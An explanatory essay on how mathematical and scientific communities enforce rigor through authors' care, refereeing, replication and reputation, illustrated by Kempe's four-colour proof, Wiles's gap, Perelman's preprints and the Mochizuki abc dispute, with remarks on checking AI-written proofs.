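# How Research Communities Enforce Standards of Rigor, and What That Means for Automated Research

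## What is rigor in research, and who enforces it?

Rigor is the standard of argument or evidence that a field requires before it treats a claim as established. Mathematicians require a proof, a chain of reasoning from accepted assumptions to the claim, with every step justified. Laboratory and social scientists require evidence, and one of their main tests is replication, in which somebody repeats a study or redoes its analysis to see whether the result holds. In both cases there is no central authority, and researchers enforce the standard on one another through what they publish, believe, build on and reward. These arrangements developed around human authors, but AI systems now write proofs and papers too, and it is an open question whether the same arrangements will hold them to the same standard.

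A gap is a step in a proof that is not justified as written, whether or not anyone can repair it. A theorem can therefore be true even if its proof has a gap. A norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that members of a field expect one another to follow and punish one another for breaking. In refereeing, or peer review, experts assess a paper submitted to a journal or conference. In mathematics, these experts are called referees. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before refereeing, or without it, often on the arXiv server, which dates from 1991.

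### The checks a claim meets

The first person to check a proof is its author. Mathematicians learn in training what a complete argument looks like, and a string of wrong announcements ruins a reputation. Emily Riehl, in her lecture slides *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, considers it important that human mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof. Such care catches the errors an author can see, but a good reputation can also make readers check less carefully. Riehl quotes Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who was dismayed to find mistakes in his own published and well-studied papers. He wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail."

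Referees check the manuscript next. They have expert knowledge but limited time. They can spot a familiar mistake, a missing case or a conflict with known results, though they check less than outsiders tend to suppose. In experimental fields they see the write-up but not the experiment, so they can miss invented measurements.

After publication, readers test a theorem when they apply it to new problems, since a false theorem will sooner or later produce a contradiction or an absurd answer. In theory any reader can also work through the proof and see why the result is true. Riehl observes that mistakes come to light when a paper has enough readers, but many papers have very few. Replication has the same weakness, and somebody also has to pay for the second experiment.

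Jobs, grants and prizes enforce rigor less directly than these other mechanisms. A hiring committee seldom examines a proof; it relies on what referees and readers already believe. The prospect of reward or disgrace gives everyone else a reason to be careful, but it doesn't detect errors, and committees will reward a wrong proof that everyone accepts.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

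In 1852, Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties and noticed that four colours were enough to keep counties that shared a stretch of border, not just a corner, different. He wondered whether four suffice for every map. Arthur Cayley revived the question at the London Mathematical Society in 1878, and a year later Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and former student of Cayley's, answered yes in the new *American Journal of Mathematics*. According to Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016), the journal's editor, J. J. Sylvester, had commissioned the paper.

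Kempe first used Euler's formula relating the numbers of countries, borders and meeting points to show that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. He then removed such a country, X, and supposed that four colours suffice for the remaining map. If X's neighbours use only three colours, X can take the fourth when it is put back, but if they use all four, no colour is left for X.

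Kempe had an ingenious device for this, now called a Kempe chain. It consists of a red country and every red or green country that can be reached from it without crossing any other colour. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves the colouring valid, because no country bordering it is red or green.

The proof is sound for the case where X has four neighbours, A, B, C and D in order around it, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If A and C lie in different red-green regions, swapping the colours in A's region turns A green and frees red for X. If A and C lie in the same region, that region and X form a closed ring, with B on one side and D on the other. B and D must then lie in different blue-yellow regions, so swapping the colours in B's region turns B yellow, leaves D unchanged and frees blue for X.

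With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Suppose A is red, B blue, C yellow, D green and E blue. If A and C lie in different red-yellow regions, or A and D in different red-green ones, a single swap works as before. Otherwise, a ring through A and C separates B from D, and a ring through A and D separates E from C. In this case Kempe made two swaps at once. He exchanged blue and green in B's region, which turned B green, and blue and yellow in E's region, which turned E yellow. This freed blue for X, and the proof seemed complete.

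Either swap works alone, but doing both can make the colouring invalid. East Tennessee State University's *The Four-Colour Theorem* explains that the chains that form the rings may cross. B's blue-green region may then touch E's blue-yellow region, and where a green country in one borders a yellow country in the other, the swaps turn both blue.

In 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper, Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which this happens. The map refuted the proof but left the theorem open. Kempe could not fix the step. Heawood kept enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice, since with a fifth colour one swap at a time is enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, with heavy use of a computer and several of Kempe's ideas.

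Nearly every check had failed in the meantime. Kempe believed that he had dealt with every case, and his editor had asked for the paper. Other people's use of the work did not expose the fault either. After Kempe published an improved version in 1880, the physicist P. G. Tait took up the subject and published two papers containing clever ideas and basic errors, according to *The four colour theorem* in MacTutor, the history of mathematics archive at St Andrews. Kempe won great acclaim for the proof, became a Fellow of the Royal Society and served as its treasurer. He was knighted in 1912, 22 years after Heawood's paper, though such honours rest on more than one article.

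One reader found the flaw in Kempe's proof by trying the method on a map intricate enough to break it. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, suggests why nobody did so sooner. Kempe's reasoning is almost entirely in prose. His sixteen diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions, and none of them applies the argument to a difficult map.

### How recent compulsory refereeing is

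Journals in Kempe's day had no general obligation to consult referees. In *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665–1965*, Moxham and Fyfe (2017) draw on the archive of the Royal Society in London to show that its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, ran the *Philosophical Transactions* as a private venture, worked hard to fill it, and only occasionally sought anyone else's judgement. Many people nevertheless assume that peer review began when he launched the journal in 1665. The Society took control in 1752, after the apothecary and satirist John Hill had mocked its weaker papers, and gave the choice of papers to a committee that voted by secret ballot without discussion. From then until 1957, the Society printed a notice in every part that it did not answer for the certainty of the facts or the soundness of the reasoning.

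The Royal Society began using written referees' reports regularly in 1832, after two fellows, Charles Babbage and Augustus Granville, had attacked its committee's methods. Early reports ranged from a single sentence to twenty closely written pages, and referees were unsure whether to criticize a paper or only recommend a decision. By 1894 the Society was worried about printing costs and was asking referees whether an author could manage with fewer illustrations. Moxham and Fyfe conclude that over three centuries the Society's referees and committees were only intermittently concerned with whether research was reliable, and that they were more often protecting the Society's money and reputation or conferring prestige.

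Elsewhere, refereeing remained optional for editors well into the twentieth century. In 1936 Einstein withdrew a paper from *Physical Review*, angry that the editor had shown it to an anonymous specialist without permission; *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) retells the episode. *Science* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* did not routinely send papers to outside referees until after the 1950s, according to *Biomedical publishing*, a history of the medical journals. *Nature* had no systematic refereeing until 1973. The historian Melinda Baldwin, interviewed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018), first thought *Nature* was an exception, but then found that many commercial journals had waited until well into the 1970s or even the 1980s. The phrase "peer review" is no older than the early 1970s. Much lasting science therefore came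 into general use without compulsory refereeing, so something else must have held its authors to a standard.

### Merton and Polanyi on why scientists obey

*The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), describes four norms, including communal ownership, universalism and organized skepticism. Under communal ownership, which Merton called "communism", findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Secrecy therefore violates the norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, whom people admired for his talent but faulted for not communicating his discoveries. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever its author's nationality, religion or class. Organized skepticism requires them to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence and the logic.

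In Merton's account, fellow experts uphold the remaining norm, disinterestedness, because they can test what scientists report. He put the "virtual absence of fraud" in science down to this "rigorous policing". He thought scientists had all sorts of motives and were not unusually selfless, and he saw no satisfactory evidence that science recruits people of unusual integrity.

The main objection to Merton's norms is that they don't describe how scientists behave. In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Ian Mitroff reported interviewing more than forty scientists who took part in the Apollo lunar missions, four times each over three years. Virtually all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. They described colleagues who looked for evidence to support their own theories and tried to refute only their opponents'. One said, "The disinterested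 scientist is a myth," and added that such a person would probably not be worth much as a scientist. Mitroff then proposed a set of counter-norms that conflict with Merton's in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974).

Part of this objection fails because Merton had separated what the institution demands from what individuals want, and partisans can police one another effectively. Mitroff's scientists also drew a firm line between bias and cheating. But several defended commitment as something a good scientist *ought* to have, which does count against disinterestedness as a shared rule. A later survey, *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, found small majorities committed to the other three norms and less clear support for disinterestedness. A small majority of its respondents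 thought researchers should change their interests to get funding.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists exercise authority over each other, with nobody above them. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes neighbouring fields. Because these areas overlap, agreement about what is good work spreads from field to field, linking even astronomy and medicine. Scientists collectively decide who gets university posts, which papers journals reject, which textbooks succeed and where grants go. They judge work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Polanyi saw that the first two criteria push researchers towards conformity, while rewarding originality encourages dissent.

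Polanyi described a case from 1947, when Lord Rayleigh published experiments in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing far more energy to a metal wire than accepted physics allowed. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but they did not believe the results or think the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they had missed nothing by ignoring them.

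When specialists judge one another's work, there may be nobody else to tell them they are wrong. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion can be mistaken and may suppress original work for a time, but he accepted that risk in order to keep out cranks. The philosopher Márta Fehér argues that he separates pure science so sharply from its applications that it can be judged only by the truths it produces, and only pure scientists decide what is true. Mathematics partly avoids this problem because mathematicians have to accept a valid counterexample, whoever finds it. Heawood didn't need to be eminent to overturn a celebrated result. But someone had to look for the error, and for eleven years the network of specialists gave people little reason to.

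### Obeying a check and internalizing a norm

Both accounts explain good conduct mainly by the presence of other people, but Merton also allowed for an internal motive. He wrote that scientists conform "on pain of sanctions" and, so far as they have internalized the norm, "on pain of psychological conflict." Unlike a researcher who takes care because someone may catch a lapse, one who has internalized the norm follows it even where no check would catch a breach. The same distinction applies to an AI system, whether or not it has a conscience, because it concerns what the system does when no check is in place.

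Merton thought that conscience and self-interest largely coincide in science, and he considered this a source of stability. It also makes the two motives hard to tell apart, because a referee can't learn from a careful proof why its author was careful. The difference shows only when a researcher could cut corners undetected, which is often possible in empirical research. A scientist can drop inconvenient data points after seeing how they affect the result, or present a lucky finding as the original hypothesis, and the finished paper may look no different from a careful one.

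Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, analysed what 3,050 researchers reported about practices of this kind. Those more committed to universalism and organized skepticism admitted to fewer of them (coefficients of −0.14 and −0.15), and those under more pressure to publish admitted to more (0.12). The effects are small, and the data come from volunteers describing their own behaviour at a single point in time. People who profess high standards may also be less willing to admit to falling short of them. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if internalized norms prevent some of these practices where policing cannot.

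Mathematics should leave less room for this, since the whole argument is on the page, but errors can still go unnoticed if nobody reads it. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had doubts about one of his own proofs. As far as he knew, study groups around the world had all stopped before reaching it, and he doubted that anyone else would ever check it. As Riehl recounts, he turned to a proof assistant, software that can verify a proof step by step, to find out whether he had been right.

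## What does a referee of a mathematics paper check?

Scholze doubted that anyone would ever read his proof to the end. A journal that sends a paper to a referee gives it at least one reader besides its author, but few people have studied how referees do this job. The fullest study is *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024). Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 members of publishers' staff, and collected more than a hundred referee reports and letters.

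### Choosing a referee

Editors at leading journals first ask senior mathematicians for quick opinions on whether a paper is important enough to check. They often give the checking to someone younger. One editor explained that younger referees read the proofs as written, while an older referee who can see how to prove a lemma, an auxiliary result used to prove the main theorem, will skip the printed proof.

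Editors usually ask for only one report on correctness because they think the work is too heavy to duplicate. They ask for more when the result is outstanding, the journal is a leading one, or the paper combines methods from several subfields. There may be very few people to choose from, and one interviewee said that perhaps five people in the world could read some papers in full detail. Some editors also ask the author to suggest someone who has already gone through the proof. They would not let an author's friend judge the paper's importance, but they accept a friend's judgment of its correctness because they regard that as a matter of fact. However, a close colleague who has absorbed the author's ideas may also have picked up the author's blind spots.

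Interviewees estimated that they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, against two to six in other disciplines. Some had spent fifty hours on one paper, and one had done nothing but referee a paper for about six weeks. Referees still spend much less time on a paper than its authors do. Rowland (2024), who has refereed more than ninety papers, writes in *How to referee a math paper* that he can spare a few days at most, and more realistically hours, for theorems that took their authors months. Usually he can neither certify the paper nor find an error in it.

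Editors don't expect referees to guarantee that a paper is correct. All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author primarily responsible for correctness, and one put the author's share at 100 per cent and the referee's at 85. In its guidelines, the American Mathematical Society asks only that the referee be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate. Some referees certify that everything is correct. Others write that they found no mistake, or admit that they skipped details but are comfortable with the overall structure. Occasionally a report covers only the first half of a paper that the editor has already held for months. One editor admitted to "grudgingly" publishing most such papers.

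### Where the referee looks

Many of the interviewees began by saying they would not read a paper line by line. A referee first looks for the outline of the argument, then spends little time on the steps they could carry out with standard techniques and most of it on those they would have no idea how to do. Someone who has worked on the problem already knows where the hard steps must be. One mathematician described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because that was where the difficulty had to come. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent, and "simply believed" the second part.

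The double swap for a country with five neighbours is an obvious place of this kind in Kempe's proof. A referee working this way would have gone straight to it, but would still have had to try it on a difficult map to find the fault.

Referees also slow down when something looks wrong. A lemma may not fit with what they know from other papers, or a theorem may seem too strong for the methods behind it. Sometimes the level of detail drops, and the referee wonders whether the author was in a hurry or unsure.

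Rowland recommends that referees prioritize testing the theorem on examples they make up over reading the proof closely. He has found quite a few false theorem statements in both submitted and published papers. The proof is usually sound, but the statement doesn't mean what the authors think it means, and it is easy to correct once somebody notices.

### The author's name as evidence

In most mathematics journals the referee knows who wrote the paper, but the author doesn't know who the referee is. The American Mathematical Society tried hiding authors' names in the 1970s and met passionate objections. In 2022 it adopted the practice in two of its journals. Many editors still consider it impractical because most papers are already on a preprint server under their authors' names.

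Referees use the author's name to decide how closely to read. They check papers less closely when the author's earlier work has held up for years than when the author has a new doctorate, and one editor thought the system would break down if every paper had to meet the standard applied to beginners. This trust extends only to areas in which the author has a record, and referees look harder when a specialist moves into a new one. Mathematicians can also earn a bad reputation. Greiffenhagen found a letter in which somebody warned an editor that a proposed referee's own papers often lacked detail.

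*How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, describes an experiment in which Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research mathematicians to rate how persuasive they found an argument, from 0 to 100. Half were told that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated analyst, and their average rating was more than 17 points higher than the others'. However, the argument was not a full proof, and the effect of the name disappeared when the mathematicians rated deductive proofs, perhaps because those proofs were simple.

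Interviews by Weber suggest that the author's name matters in real proofs too, when the reader gets stuck. Six of eight mathematicians said the author's identity would influence how they read a proof. One said they would assume a mathematician friend's steps were correct and work hard to justify each one, but would be less inclined to puzzle over an odd step in a student's proof. Whether readers blame themselves or the writer for an unexplained step can therefore depend on who wrote it.

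### Gaps are more common than errors

Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a proof, and much more often find a step they can't follow. Published proofs deliberately leave out many details, because a proof that included them all would be too long to take in. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, use the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between two kinds of gap, which can look the same on the page. In an enthymematic gap, the author has checked the details and left them out for style or brevity, while in an untraversed gap, the author has never tried to verify directly that each statement follows from the ones before it.

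The referee therefore has to ask the author about a doubtful step. Sometimes the author resolves the difficulty with a few lines. Sometimes there was no difficulty, and one referee wrote in a second report that he or she no longer knew why the step had seemed objectionable. In other cases, a repair forces changes elsewhere and opens a new gap. Patience runs out after two or three rounds, and the editor may then drop the paper even though nobody has shown it to be wrong.

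None of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that authors deliberately hid weak steps. They thought errors occur where the author sees nothing to explain. A referee's puzzlement is therefore valuable even when the referee can't say what is wrong, but it can also leave both referee and author unable to make progress. One interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that they didn't believe but could not find a mistake in. An editor got no replies to requests for opinions on another paper, then learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found the error yet.

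### The gap in Wiles's proof

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. One of the referees was Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton. Greiffenhagen recounts, from Simon Singh's book on the theorem, that two referees spent a whole summer on the manuscript and emailed Wiles questions daily. Wiles could easily answer almost all of them, because the apparent gaps were only details he had omitted. Then they asked one he could not answer. Katz had not noticed the problem earlier, when he attended a lecture course in which Wiles went through the proof.

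Wiles needed the faulty step to put an upper bound on the size of a Selmer group, an algebraic object on which the rest of the argument depended. He had extended a recent technique to obtain the bound, but the extension did not work. He tried to fix it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor, a former student. In September 1994 he realized that what remained of the technique was enough to rescue an approach he had abandoned earlier, which used Iwasawa theory. This approach avoided the faulty step, which was never repaired, but it required another result. Wiles and Taylor proved that result in a second, joint paper, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published both papers in 1995.

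Very few papers get this treatment. The problem was more than 350 years old and everyone in the field wanted to know whether the proof was right, so expert referees were willing to spend a summer checking it. The author answered their questions within the day, whereas an ordinary exchange of reports can take months. Katz also kept pressing a point that Wiles, who knew the argument far better, had believed was settled. Katz's experience in the lecture course suggests that the gap might otherwise have been missed. Even as an expert, he did not find it by following the main line of the argument, only by later asking for a justification of each step.

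### How far the studies agree

Smaller studies support Greiffenhagen's main point that referees differ widely in how much they check. Geist and colleagues wrote to 27 journal editors and heard from 13. Of the eleven who answered a question about proofs, six wanted referees to check all of them in detail and five wanted them to check some, though one of the six added that checking some would realistically be enough. The editors estimated that, on average, 52 per cent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61 per cent among editors of top journals and 43 per cent among editors of middle-rank journals. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and, according to Greiffenhagen's summary, found that referees compared a result with what they already knew and examined in detail mainly what looked surprising or suspicious.

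The evidence on reputation is more divided. Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, surveyed 118 mathematicians about reading published proofs and about refereeing. Weber and colleagues report that, of the 54 with refereeing experience, 39 per cent said it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a proof they were refereeing because they trusted its author, and 41 per cent disagreed. Of all 118, 83 per cent said the same about proofs already in a respected journal. Many mathematicians thus seem to read more sceptically as referees than as readers of published proofs. Heinze (2010) found less trust of any kind. Most mathematicians in his exploratory study relied mainly on their own checking and accepted other people's verification only in some cases.

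These samples are small, and the people in them chose to take part. Greiffenhagen's 95 interviews go into more detail than a questionnaire can, but the editors he interviewed talked mostly about highly ranked journals and shared only the reports they were willing to share. People may also be wrong about their own habits. In the survey by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 92 per cent said it was not uncommon for them to skim a published proof for its main ideas before reading it properly. But *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018), which recorded the eye movements of expert mathematicians reading research papers, reports no evidence of skimming. None of the refereeing studies by Greiffenhagen, Geist and colleagues, Mejia-Ramos and Weber, or Andersen gave referees papers with known errors and counted how many they caught, so nobody can work out from these studies what fraction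 of wrong proofs gets through.

Geist and colleagues tried a more indirect measure, which was whether two referees of the same paper reach the same verdict. Journals that use one referee can't supply such data, so they turned to conferences, one in mathematics and seven in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. They calculated Cohen's kappa, defined as

κ = (F − E) / (1 − E),

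where F is the observed rate of agreement and E is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when referees agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The mathematics conference scored 0.78 and the computer science conferences between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13.

A referee's verdict depends on whether the paper seems new and interesting as well as on whether the proof is right, so agreement between referees doesn't measure only how well they check proofs. Suppose that a fifth of submissions are wrong, that every referee detects all of them, and that each referee independently accepts a random half of the correct ones, as a matter of taste. Two referees will agree on all the wrong papers and on half of the correct ones, so F is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Each accepts 40 per cent of all papers and rejects 60 per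 cent, so E is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Kappa is then only about 0.17, although these referees never miss an error. Conversely, referees who share the same tastes can have a high kappa while missing many errors. The figure of 0.78, which comes from a single conference with 76 papers, may reflect what mathematicians like as much as how well they check.

### When selective checking fails

Editors defend selective checking as a sensible use of limited time. A specialist knows which step defeated earlier attempts at a problem, and can usually fix a slip in a routine step. Ten hours spent on the hard step should therefore catch more fatal errors than ten hours spread evenly over seventy pages. Rowland adds that a referee who only checks that each line follows from the last is likely to make the same subtle mistakes as the authors. He quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought that people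 are poor at checking the formal correctness of proofs but quite good at detecting potential weaknesses in them.

This is a good argument when the referee knows the field and the author has been careful. It is weaker when author and referee find the same false step obvious, which can happen because they have usually had similar training. A second referee helps, so journals that rely on one report are less protected against such errors. *The role of testimony in mathematics*, a 2020 article in *Synthese*, argues that experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each one who finds no error makes a serious error less likely.

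Referees say they check beginners' proofs more strictly, which should keep out errors, but they also give beginners less benefit of the doubt when a correct step is hard to follow. They may let an established author's wrong step pass because they assume they don't know enough to understand it. One of Greiffenhagen's editors worried most about papers by very good mathematicians on difficult, technical subjects, where everyone believes the theorem but the proof fails in a deep and subtle way.

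Long proofs are even harder to check. Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem about minimal surfaces ran to 1,728 pages in preprint. Thomas Hales, quoted by Geist and colleagues, said he would be very fortunate to work through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to justify citing it. Stoimenow (2012), in *Conduct and correctness in mathematical publishing*, describes a subtle error in one of the main results of a research monograph. He says it went unnoticed for about fifteen years while other papers came to depend on the result. He gives one side of a bitter dispute and withholds the authors' names, but he reports that one journal editor confirmed the mistake.

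When the style of argument is unfamiliar, a referee may not know where the hard step is. Shinichi Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, rest on concepts that few other mathematicians had learned. A referee of such work can't skip to the hard step, and has to either study for months or trust the author.

Readers of a published paper can't tell which kind of check it had, because referee reports are confidential, but they tend to assume it was a good one. Weber and colleagues report that 72 per cent of 118 mathematicians surveyed said it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof correct because it had appeared in an academic journal. Some of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed refuse papers that rely on a result no journal has yet accepted. Yet his interviewees claimed only that peer review "adds a bit of certainty", and several thought that lower-ranked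 journals hardly refereed papers at all.

Several of these habits work less well when an AI system wrote the proof. Referees have learned where proofs fail by reading human authors, so they skip steps that no trained mathematician would get wrong, and an AI system may make errors in those steps. If the system writes every page with the same fluency, referees also can't rely on a sudden change in the level of detail as a warning sign. Rowland can leave proof-checking to authors because they were trained to do it, but a person who submits a machine's proof may not have checked it. Editors were already telling Greiffenhagen that they had too many papers and too few referees.

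## How does a mathematical community come to accept or reject a proof?

Specialists accept a theorem when they are willing to use it in their own work without checking it again. Nobody votes on this or announces it. It can happen without publication, or years before or after a journal's decision, and a journal can publish a proof that most specialists don't believe. Occasionally mathematicians have to withdraw their acceptance.

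### Perelman's three preprints

The Poincaré conjecture says that if every loop in a three-dimensional space of finite size with no boundary can shrink to a point, the space is a sphere, apart from stretching and bending. The conjecture grew out of an error. Henri Poincaré, who founded algebraic topology in a series of papers beginning in 1895, asserted that a weaker condition was enough. As Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) recount in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, he then discovered a space that met the weaker condition but was not a sphere, and this led him to the conjecture.

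Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in three preprints that he posted on the arXiv in 2002 and 2003. He used Ricci flow, a process that evens out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through metal, and showed how to continue the process when part of the space pinches off. He never submitted the preprints to a journal. Fukui recounts that several teams checked his arguments and filled in the steps he had left out, publishing their work in long papers and books, one of which set off a dispute about credit. Perelman was awarded a Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2010, and he declined both.

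Experts checked this proof far more thoroughly than an ordinary referee would have, although no editor had asked them to. They had good reason to spend years on somebody else's proof, because the problem was a century old and had a prize attached.

### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, released four papers that he claimed proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c, but for 3 + 125 = 128 these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, much smaller than c. The conjecture states that for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy c > d^(1+ε).

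Mochizuki's papers ran to about 500 pages in a language of his own, which he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. According to the number theorist Andrew Granville, in *Accepted Proofs* (2023), Mochizuki made no attempt to compare his concepts with standard ones. When experts asked for a more familiar explanation, he told them that everything was clearly defined and that they had a responsibility to study it from first principles. O'Neil took the opposite view to Mochizuki's in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (November 2012). She argued that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that they have no duty to try to understand it.

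Vesselin Dimitrov then derived a more usable version of Mochizuki's result and found counterexamples, so the original claim was false. Mochizuki weakened one statement just enough to avoid them. Long proofs often need small corrections, but Granville reports that this correction was so slight that people wondered whether the new version had counterexamples too. A small group of researchers studied the theory and found it plausible, but most leading specialists were unwilling to spend the time on it.

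In March 2018 Scholze and the number theorist Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that the proof failed at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki rejected their criticism, and in 2021 the *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* published all four papers. The journal belongs to Mochizuki's own institute and he is its chief editor, although a special committee that excluded him made the decision. The proof still did not gain general acceptance after publication. In 2023 the entrepreneur Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in the theory.

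### The dispute over Corollary 3.12

The clearest outline of the disputed step comes from Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians who want to check it in Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Mochizuki's aim is to bound a number h that measures the size of certain quantities attached to an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic curve. It is enough to find a whole number N of at least 2 and a comparatively small C for which

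N·h ≤ h + C,

because h can then be no larger than C/(N − 1). If 3h is at most h + 10, for example, h is at most 5.

Known methods give such an inequality only for rare, special curves. For other curves, Mochizuki sets up two copies of ordinary arithmetic and links them so that a quantity q in one corresponds to its Nth power in the other. Taking the Nth power multiplies the quantity's size by N on a logarithmic scale. If sizes in the two copies agreed up to a small error, the inequality would follow.

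However, the link preserves multiplication and not addition. Squaring has the same defect, since 3² × 5² equals (3 × 5)² but 3² + 5² does not equal (3 + 5)². A size calculated in one copy therefore has no automatic meaning in the other. Mochizuki's Theorem 3.11 describes a procedure that uses only what the copies share. Because this is limited information, the procedure gives a range of possible results. Corollary 3.12 then states that

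−|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|,

where the left side is the size of the original object, calculated directly, and the right side is an upper limit on the sizes in that range. The inequality holds if the original object's size is among them. Mochizuki maintains that it must be, because the direct calculation and the procedure are two equivalent ways of finding the same size.

Scholze and Stix objected that these calculations involve several copies of the number line, which nobody can match up consistently. They arranged six copies in a hexagon. Going round it one way multiplies a size by the average of 1², 2², …, m², while going the other way leaves the size unchanged. Here m grows with a prime number ℓ that Mochizuki fixes at the start, and when m is 5, the factor is 11. The factor grows like ℓ², and correcting for it would make the inequality useless for proving abc. They did not think small modifications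 could fix the strategy.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged objects that his theory has to keep apart. By then the two sides were barely talking to each other. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes a 65-page manuscript in which he answered his critics without naming Scholze or Stix, and called them "the redundant copies school".

LANA's members agree that the hexagon is inconsistent, and note that Mochizuki has made the same point. They don't think this alone defeats his argument. As they understand it, the argument compares two calculations within one copy of arithmetic and doesn't need the hexagon to be consistent, but it needs a proof that the two calculations agree for some permitted choice of the ambiguous data. In their interim report of July 2026, they write that this agreement is "not manifestly false", but they have no proof of it. Many of them believe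 the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalize, though they did not reach complete consensus. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the group is still suspending judgement on whether the gap is real or its members have failed to understand the theory deeply enough.

This is better evidence of a gap than the early complaints that nobody could read the papers. LANA's members have held intensive meetings since February 2025 and have put their questions to Mochizuki. One member, Hoshi, took part in the 2018 discussions. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), Mochizuki still describes the logic as "rather simple" and sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. But by April 2026 his own group had written only skeleton code for the last part of the disputed step, and LANA's members say the code leaves many components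 as black boxes.

Observers disagree about what LANA's findings mean. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded that the journal had published a proof with a gap and that its refereeing had failed. A reader objected that LANA does not locate the problem where Scholze and Stix did. Woit, who calls his view a non-expert opinion, replied that the argument still fails at the same point. Both positions are defensible, because Scholze and Stix question the same passage as LANA but for different reasons. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, takes a third position, that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete and that Joshi's own broader theory supplies what is missing.

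Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that on 7 December Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the conjecture, working heavily with the company's AI system Claude. Their proof doesn't settle whether Mochizuki's is sound, because a true statement can still have a faulty proof.

### Accepted work with errors in it

Mathematicians have also accepted results too readily. From the 1880s to the 1930s, an Italian school of geometers proved many deep theorems about curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations, but its foundations were unsound and some of its claims were false. Francesco Severi, one of its leaders, studied finite collections of points on a surface, treating two as equivalent if one could be moved into the other in a certain algebraic way. He presumed that finitely many parameters would describe all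 the resulting classes. In the late 1960s, David Mumford showed that on a large class of surfaces no finite number is enough.

By then Oscar Zariski and André Weil had rebuilt algebraic geometry on commutative algebra, which gave exact definitions to the field's intuitive notions. Much of the Italian school's work turned out to be right, but mathematicians had to prove it again. The school's members had read and taught one another's results for decades. They probably missed the errors because they shared the intuition that had produced them.

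In 1983, the leaders of the effort to classify the finite simple groups announced that the proof was complete, although one large case was still open. Finite groups describe symmetries, and the simple ones are the pieces from which all the others are built, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group, and its proof spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. In 2004, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the remaining case, that of the "quasithin" groups, in more than twelve hundred pages.

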